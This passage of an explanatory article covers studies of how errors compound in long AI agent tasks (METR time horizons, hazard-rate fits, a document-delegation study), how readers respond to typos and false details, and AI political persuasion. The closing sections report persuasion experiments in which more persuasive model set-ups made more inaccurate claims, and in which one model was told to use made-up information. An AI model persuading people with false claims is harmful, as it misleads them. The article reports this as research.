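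A faster fall in the success rate would not be good evidence of persistent errors anyway, since the first error decides the result under strict scoring. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of a task in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. That could just as easily mean the long tasks were harder from the start. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks grew longer, bad planning and memory failures became the dominant causes of failure. Accumulated earlier errors were only one of their seven categories.

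### When the mistake stays in the document

An error can also persist outside the conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 fields of work. The models were asked to make each edit and then reverse it. For example, a model might split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the final document with the original. Each edit took place in a new session, so the document was the model's only record of its earlier mistakes.

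After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code made the results slightly worse. Larger documents were damaged more, and the gap widened as the edits accumulated. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 percentage points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20.

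The damage built up more slowly as the edits continued. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content through the first pair of edits. If it had preserved the same share each time, 56% would have remained after ten pairs, but 71.5% did. In runs of 100 edits, the losses slowed further but did not stop. The slowdown may simply mean that the most fragile documents were damaged first. About 80% of the total damage came from occasional large failures, in which preservation fell by at least ten points in a single pair of edits. Laban and colleagues found that better models had these failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

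Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking, and says that commercial products can reduce the damage by verifying each stage. It also stresses that the results depend heavily on the material. Python code, for example, lost less than 1% on average.

Removing a mistake from an agent's history can lead to more mistakes if the wrong value is still in the agent's work. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped other agents in the middle of filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. One of the two models then took over. With the history unchanged, it got 50% of the next few entries right, including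 in most cases the one that was already wrong. This fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. When they left the mistake in the history and added a note explaining it, the figure was 66%.

Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the original self-conditioning experiment had no external environment where an error could persist. When an agent works with a real database, the record of a mistake can make further mistakes more likely, but it is also the agent's best evidence that something needs fixing.

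### How far does independence hold?

Step errors can be almost independent when the steps have little to do with each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested chains of problems linked only by a shared context. The correlation between errors was near zero in three of four tests and 0.09 in the other. In the same study, agents also did simulated household chores, where each action changes what the agent can do next. When the first error came early, only 3% of runs succeeded in one group and 6% in another.

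The risk of failure doesn't always rise steadily over longer runs either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps and estimated which step was decisive in each. The median was 28% of the way through. If the risk were constant, the median for an agent that fails half its runs would be about 42%, so these agents tended to make their decisive mistakes earlier than a constant risk would predict. Chen and colleagues describe a different pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes gets stuck in a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovers. These loops have no clear connection with how full the model's context is.

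One error does not always lead to another. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in runs by agents using websites and desktop software, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. They also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, though agents probably recover more often from every kind of error when tasks are easier or models are better, which could explain some of this pattern.

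Based on these studies, independence is a poor description of errors by agents whose steps build on each other. The formula pⁿ can still give a reasonable estimate of the chance of a perfect run, as long as p comes from runs of similar length that have not yet gone wrong. It is much less useful for predicting how a run will end after its first mistake, which is where most of the dependence occurs.

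The evidence also comes from models of very different ages. The clearest demonstration of self-conditioning used models from 2025 that answered without reasoning, and many of Mittal's models were older. The delegation study covered the leading models of early 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are among the newest models tested in this work, but neither was among the strongest available by December 2026.

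## Does success really fall exponentially with task length?

If every step carried the same independent risk, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of finishing it. This is hard to check because nobody knows how many steps most real tasks have. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Most of the debate over whether success falls exponentially is based on METR's data.

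### Measuring tasks in human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One 56-minute task, similar to a small piece of the database migration, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

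People with the relevant skills attempted most of the tasks against the clock. For each task, the team took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where they had no usable human time, they relied on estimates. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Finally, the team fitted a curve to each agent's results:

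chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

A time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimates are also imprecise. In a 2026 METR note on their limitations, Thomas Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

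### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given point among attempts that have not yet failed. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute of human time that a task requires. In that case

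chance of success = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance with a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance with a three-hour task. This is the formula pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. It doesn't require the steps to be equal, only that one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

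Ord judged that his curve, which has one adjustable number for each agent, fitted about as well as METR's, which has two. As with step horizons, a constant hazard rate makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated these horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the figures METR reported that month as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The half-life model's prediction of 0.32 lies between the two ratios.

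Ord treated the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many required subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People fit the pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. But the human results also combine people of different abilities, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

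### Evidence that the hazard rate falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive. It has a second adjustable number, k, which lets the hazard rate change:

chance of success = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls.

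Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the estimates as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Better models had a lower λ, which lengthens every horizon by the same factor without changing the curve's shape. This matches Kwa and colleagues' finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively.

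In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model, which indicates a declining hazard rate. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since adding an adjustable number like k to a curve always makes it fit at least as well.

METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, though. Alexander Barry later compared several curves in a research note for METR (2026), testing each on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and log-logistic curves did similarly well, and a log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best.

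### What the curves imply for a 10-hour horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The table compares a constant hazard rate, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's curve with β = 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
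| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. An agent with a fair chance of completing a 40-hour task may therefore be unreliable on a task of a few minutes.

The last two columns are almost the same for long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly 12. Ord reports an even larger gap: the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A company that needs a 99% chance of success can't use a 50% horizon to decide how much work to give its agent.

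METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Results on very short tasks can even distort the 50% horizon. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

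### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A k below 1 in METR's data doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, though it seems to mean that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. The data compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and don't follow agents through a task.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The rates never change during a task, and one error makes the attempt fail. The last column shows the success rates a researcher would predict after fitting a single constant error rate to the overall result at 20 steps.

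| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Predicted from 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 13% |
| 200 | 82% | practically 0 | 41% | 2% |

By 100 steps, the agent is failing nearly all the hard tasks, so making the tasks even longer reduces success mainly on the easy ones, and only slowly. The overall hazard rate therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task. Ord's 2025 essay had already raised this possibility in a footnote.

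The same thing can happen when an agent becomes less reliable as it works. Suppose both error rates double after step 50, to 0.2% and 10%. Success at 100 steps is then 86% on the easy tasks and almost zero on the hard ones, or 43% overall. A Weibull curve that passes through 67% at 20 steps and 43% at 100 has a k of about 0.46. A researcher who saw only the overall results would conclude that the hazard rate fell, even though it rose in every task.

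Hamilton's results are therefore compatible with self-conditioning and with the rising error rates in the running-total experiment. Zhao proves more generally that if tasks differ enough in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks can come from any k of 0.6 or more within each task, including values above 1.

METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, it would get the same result six times out of six on only about 3% of them.

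In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found similar agreement between attempts in METR's data on 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task, the figure would be about 60%.

### Running the same task twice

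Zhao used these repeated attempts to look for changes in the hazard rate within tasks. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both involve the same total risk. If the rate falls during a task, two one-hour attempts are riskier, because the agent has to get through the riskier first hour twice. If the rate rises, they are safer. The comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

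Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that hazard rates fall within tasks. In the older of two datasets, the results pointed towards a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer one, they pointed towards a rising rate for nine out of ten in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Even the results that point to a rising rate depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task of the same kind. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer goes into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did the same 24 steps as a complete task or as the first half of a 48-step task. In the first experiment, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short task, but only 573 of 800 attempts at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had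 a success rate on 48 steps that was about 32 percentage points lower when they were the first half of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task.

The longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers to work from, which accounted for most of the difference with Qwen3-8B and about half of it with gpt-oss-20b. A long task can therefore be harder from an early stage, before any errors build up. Researchers who record only whether each attempt succeeded usually can't distinguish this early difficulty from an error rate that rises during the attempt.

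Zhao's experiments also recorded which steps were wrong, and on at least some of the problems, failures accumulated faster in the second half of an attempt. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of a 48-step chain as a new task, with the correct intermediate value to start from, its error rate returned to roughly that of a 24-step task. This fits the earlier evidence that error rates can rise within a run, although arithmetic chains are much simpler than an agent's usual work.

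### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

The hazard rates in METR's data are per minute of human time, so whether they appear to rise or fall also depends on how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian studied this by estimating the difficulty of 228 of METR's tasks from the results of the 26 models, allowing for differences in the models' abilities, and comparing each task's difficulty with the time people needed.

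The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty well overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Most of the improvement in prediction was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the choice of curve made little difference for the strongest models.

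A flat stretch like this can look like a falling hazard rate. If a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one, the extra 28 minutes add almost no risk of failure, whether or not the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Errors in the human times can have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. METR therefore counts some long tasks as short and some short ones as long, which makes success appear to fall more gradually than it does. A more gradual curve would generally give a lower k.

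The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

Outside software engineering, the time a task takes a person can be a poorer guide to how hard it is for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76% of the computer tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour, because agents have trouble reading and operating what is on the screen. Kwa puts time horizons for visual computer tasks at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. An agent with a 10-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only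 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer tasks.

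## How do readers treat mistakes in a persuasive message?

Readers of the charity's letter take words less literally than database software takes commands. They correct some mistakes without thinking and never notice others. But a reader who understands a misspelled word may still trust the letter less because of it.

### Reading what the writer meant

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) asked people about sentences like this, for example whether the daughter had received anything. A "yes" meant that the reader had mentally put back a missing "to". *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that readers in that study chose the sensible meaning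 30% to 50% of the time when adding or removing one small word would make sense of the sentence. They did so less than 10% of the time with sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which needs two extra words to become "The ball was kicked by the girl".

The theory behind the experiment treats reading as a guess about what the writer intended:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

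The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that anyone would want to express that meaning. The second is the chance that a writer who wanted to express it would produce the words on the page. Suppose a reader expects one sentence in 1,000 to describe something absurd, and expects writers to drop or add a small word in one sentence in 200. A missing "to" is then five times as likely as a writer who meant that a daughter was given to a candle. If the sensible meaning requires two such slips, their joint probability is one in 40,000, and the absurd meaning is 40 times as likely.

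These figures are invented, and real readers do more than count missing words. Zhan and colleagues mention a study in which people often corrected "The package fell from the floor to the table", apparently by swapping two words. Readers also adapt to the writer. MIT News' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* reports that they make fewer corrections when a large share of the sentences are silly, because they start to doubt that so many could be mistakes. In 2017 Gibson and colleagues found that listeners corrected silly sentences more often when the speaker had a foreign accent, which fits the idea that they expected more slips.

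People even seem to know which mistakes are common. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked native English speakers to correct sentences such as "The rug under the chairs are handmade". Changing "rug" to "rugs" is the smaller edit, but people who make this kind of mistake get the verb wrong more often than the noun. The corrections reflected how often people make each error and how likely each meaning was.

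Readers can correct the charity's "recieve" more easily than any of these examples, since only one English word fits. The wrong number of meals is much harder to correct, because 5,000 is as plausible as 4,000 and readers have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Mistakes that readers miss

Sometimes readers don't work out exactly what a sentence says. The psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues call this "good-enough" processing. On this view, as *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* explains, people try to understand a message quickly and may settle for an inaccurate picture of it unless their task demands more. In Ferreira's best-known experiment, people had to say who did what in sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man". They often got it wrong, presumably because dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs.

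*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* notes that researchers still disagree about whether people misunderstand such sentences or only make mistakes when answering questions about them. The task matters, because readers in Gibson and colleagues' study took "The girl was kicked by the ball" literally more than 90% of the time.

Readers can also miss a false detail even when they know the truth. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that the Bible story is about Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that people gave this kind of answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions, despite a warning that some questions might be impossible to answer. The rate fell to 26.5% for true-or-false statements that began with the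 false name. People no longer missed the error when Nixon replaced Moses.

A false detail is easier to miss when it fits the subject. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists results from a 1993 study in which Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 73% and 93% noticed the problem for a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did for a plane crash, which people probably associate more strongly with deaths. When the question mentioned "surviving dead", only 23% objected.

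Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss false details because they aren't trying. In their first experiment, 98 students answered multiple-choice questions, 20 of which contained a false detail. The students missed nearly half of the false details, even though every question offered "can't say" as an answer. Paying people for correct answers in later experiments helped only a little. Asking people to be careful may work better. In a Dutch experiment that Büttner lists, people missed 33% of the false details under balanced instructions and 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy.

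Politeness doesn't seem to cause the Moses illusion. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect a speaker to cooperate with them, and so look for a sensible meaning in whatever the speaker says. People might therefore notice "Moses" and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking for literal answers under one set of instructions and telling people to ignore small inconsistencies under another. If people normally notice the mistake and then decide to overlook it, ignoring it should take an extra step. But they were faster and made fewer errors when they could ignore inconsistencies. The students' failure to use the "can't say" option is also evidence against the politeness explanation. Grice's assumption better describes how readers treat the mother, the daughter and the candle.

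In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) tested whether a typo or missing word makes readers more alert to a false detail in the same sentence. The added mistake distracted people from the false detail, and there was no clear sign that it made them read more carefully. In an earlier experiment by Song and Schwarz, however, people missed false details less often when the text was harder to read.

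### What a typo costs

In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how typos affect readers' ratings by asking 100 people in Britain to rate nine short texts about multiple sclerosis. Each text had 70 to 100 words and resembled a post in an online health forum. There were three versions of each text, with zero, two or five typos, and each participant saw a mixture of versions. The typos, such as "pisitive" for "positive", were easy to notice and easy to understand.

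Participants moved a slider between "completely untrustworthy" and "completely trustworthy", which the researchers recorded as a score from 0 to 100. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about spelling. They chose multiple sclerosis as the topic because most healthy people would know too little about it to judge the content.

Two typos lowered the average score by 5.9 points, or about 3.0 per typo, and five lowered it by 13.5, or 2.7 per typo. If readers had dismissed any writer who made mistakes, two typos would have lowered the score as much as five did.

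An earlier study by the same team, *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), tested whether penalties for different kinds of mistake add up. In it, 301 people rated similar texts. Five misspellings lowered trust by 8.9 points, and five words or phrases in capital letters lowered it by 6.4. A text with both lost 14.3 points, compared with the 15.3 expected if the separate penalties added up, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The penalty for five misspellings was smaller than in the 2022 experiment, although the margins of error for the two results overlap.

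The table shows the 2022 results for a text that scored in the middle of the range when it had no typos. The last column is for a series system, such as a migration in which every step is required.

| Uncorrected mistakes | Trust score | Share of trust left | Series system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 100% | works |
| 2 | 41.8 | 88% | fails |
| 5 | 34.1 | 72% | fails |

This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a trivial typo against the failure of a required step. A dead donation link would be a closer match. But even the same small mistake can have different effects. A donor who reads "recieve" knows what the charity means, but if an agent names a database column "recieved_date", every later command that uses the correct spelling will fail until someone finds the mistake.

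A proportional loss and a fixed loss fit these results equally well. If each typo removed 6.5% of the remaining trust, the text in the table would score 41.7 with two typos and 34.1 with five. A fixed loss can't continue indefinitely, since the score would reach zero at about 18 typos.

An average can also hide readers who don't forgive mistakes at all. Suppose five typos make 28 readers out of 100 stop trusting the text completely, while the other 72 don't care. Average trust falls by about as much as if all 100 had become slightly more doubtful. The difference hardly matters for a mailing to 100,000 people, but it matters a great deal for a letter to one wealthy donor, who might be a reader who stops trusting it completely.

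### Harsher readers

A loss of 13.5 points is large compared with the effect of what the texts said. Without typos, the most trusted text scored 28.6 points higher than the least trusted one, so the loss from five typos was nearly half that gap. The typos didn't make the text hard to understand, so readers were probably judging the writer. When Witchel and colleagues asked another 30 people to explain their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar. The researchers acknowledge as a limit of their study that readers who know more about a subject may rely less on such clues.

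Recruiters punish spelling mistakes too. In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) had 445 recruiters in Flanders each judge three invented CVs for jobs that included both office and manual work. Two spelling errors lowered the probability of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and five lowered it by 18.5. That is about 3.7 points per error in both cases, so the penalty was again close to additive. About half of the penalty came from what recruiters inferred about the applicant. Perceived lower mental ability accounted for 32% of the penalty, lower conscientiousness for 12% and weaker interpersonal skills for 9%.

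Even a gradual penalty can lead to an all-or-nothing result when applicants compete. If ten people are about equally qualified and the recruiter can interview three, a small deduction for a typo may be enough to keep one of them from getting an interview, although the recruiter doesn't consider the typo disqualifying.

Recruiters don't all react the same way, though. Sterkens and colleagues describe a French experiment by Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux with 536 recruiters, in which only those with considerable spelling ability penalised the errors. Witchel and colleagues report that ten errors in that experiment did no more harm than five.

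In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) asked 83 Americans to imagine they were looking for a housemate and to rate the writers of 12 emails. Some emails had two to four typos, such as "abuot", and others had the same number of sound-alike mistakes, such as "your" for "you're". On a seven-point scale, a typical email with typos scored 0.47 points lower than a correct one, and one with sound-alike mistakes scored 0.22 points lower. The typos may have lowered the ratings more because they were easier to notice.

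Extraverts were more lenient about both typos and wrong words. Less agreeable people were harsher about wrong words, while people who were more conscientious or less open were harsher about typos. Age and time spent reading for pleasure made no clear difference. Surprisingly, the people who cared most about grammar reacted less strongly to typos. These differences were small, and with only 83 participants, some may be due to chance.

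### Does less trust mean less persuasion?

A reader can think less of a writer and still be persuaded. Witchel and colleagues came close to measuring persuasion by telling participants that a trustworthy text was one they would be prepared to act on. But participants didn't have to act on the texts, and the researchers didn't measure whether the texts changed anyone's beliefs about multiple sclerosis. The recruiters judged imaginary applicants, and Boland and Queen's participants weren't going to live with anyone they rated.

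*Fatale spelfouten?* (Janssen and Jansen, 2016) describes the experiment most like the charity's letter. In it, 398 people read either a job application or a letter asking for sponsorship. Some versions contained spelling errors, and again no money changed hands. The errors affected readers' judgements in much the same way in both kinds of letter, but they lowered the expected chance of success by lowering readers' opinion of the writer in the job applications and of the text in the sponsorship letters.

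Boland and Queen cite research by Hucks in which typos made real loan requests less likely to receive funding. *Impression formation on online dating sites* (van der Zanden, Schouten and colleagues, 2020) found that language errors in dating profiles made readers less interested in a date, though this is an intention rather than a decision.

Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, measured attitudes directly, but they varied the quality of the arguments, not the number of errors. In one experiment, people read an interview about moving a railway line. The strong argument was that the journey would be 30 minutes shorter, and the three weak ones included a less curvy route and less vibration. Average support on a five-point scale was 3.75 with the strong argument alone, 2.70 with only the weak ones, and 3.47 with all four. Adding the weak arguments to the strong one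 lowered support somewhat, but it stayed much closer to the level for the strong argument alone than to the level for the weak ones.

In another of Obermaier and Koch's experiments, about renovating a cultural centre, adding three weak arguments raised support from 3.88 to 4.22. They suspect that readers found these arguments too similar in strength to the main one. Neither experiment included people who read no arguments, so we can't tell what share of the strong argument's persuasive effect survived. But the results do show that adding weaker material can help a message, whereas adding a required step never helps a migration.

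Language models seldom misspell words, so a typo in the charity's letter would be more typical of a human writer. A model's letter is more likely to contain a weak argument or a false number, and its correct spelling may make readers less likely to suspect either. The recruiters took misspelled words as a sign of low ability and carelessness. If donors take correct spelling as a sign of ability and care, a model's letter will benefit even if no one has checked the number of meals.

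## Do false claims weaken AI persuasion?

A typo makes readers trust the writer a little less, but a false number, like the charity's 5,000 meals, may not affect their trust unless someone checks it. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of factual claims that language models made while trying to change people's minds. Many of the claims were false, but the models still persuaded people.

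### What a message can't do without

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages about ten American political issues. In the experiment, 25,982 adults in the United States read a message from a model, a message by a human writer, or, in the control group, neither, and then gave their opinions. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were among the strongest models of the time.

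To find out why size helped at all, the team scored the messages for length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was a score out of three for whether the messages were legible, stayed on the assigned topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored two or less had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and three. Once the team allowed for this score, size no longer made a significant difference.

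A persuasive message therefore has required parts, as a migration does, but far fewer. For example, a letter that argues against giving to the charity will not raise money, however well it reads. The two strongest models met all three requirements every time, but truth was not one of the requirements. This part of the analysis was not planned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that increasing model size would soon stop making single messages more persuasive. Most of the later gains came from other changes, such as letting the model hold a conversation and telling it to use more facts.

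### More facts, more errors

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more when GPT-4.5 did.

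Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to use certain campaigners' techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views first, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

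The team then used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of the same model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic results correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy).

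The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which the team calls information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in the study. When different instructions led models to make more claims, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

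### If every claim had to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be with the best combination of everything they had tested. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations, then measured how far those conversations had moved opinion. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that errors are independent.

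| | Average conversation | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Expected inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Chance that every claim is accurate | 38% | 0.04% |

These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, even though only 70.3% of the claims were accurate. If a conversation worked like the database migration, one inaccurate claim would be enough to ruin it. With an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, the chance of getting them all right is 0.703 to the power of 22.1, or about 1 in 2,400. An agent with the same reliability per step would have only an even chance of completing two steps.

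The 1 in 2,400 figure is only a rough guide, because inaccurate claims probably cluster in some conversations, which would leave more of the others free of them. The 15.9 points are an average change in opinion, not the share of people persuaded. Even so, a conversation can clearly still be persuasive with six or seven inaccurate claims in it.

But the inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. When the team compared conditions and accounted for the total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. In a separate test, the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. This was a weak test because inaccuracy rose so little, but it gives no sign that using made-up information helped.

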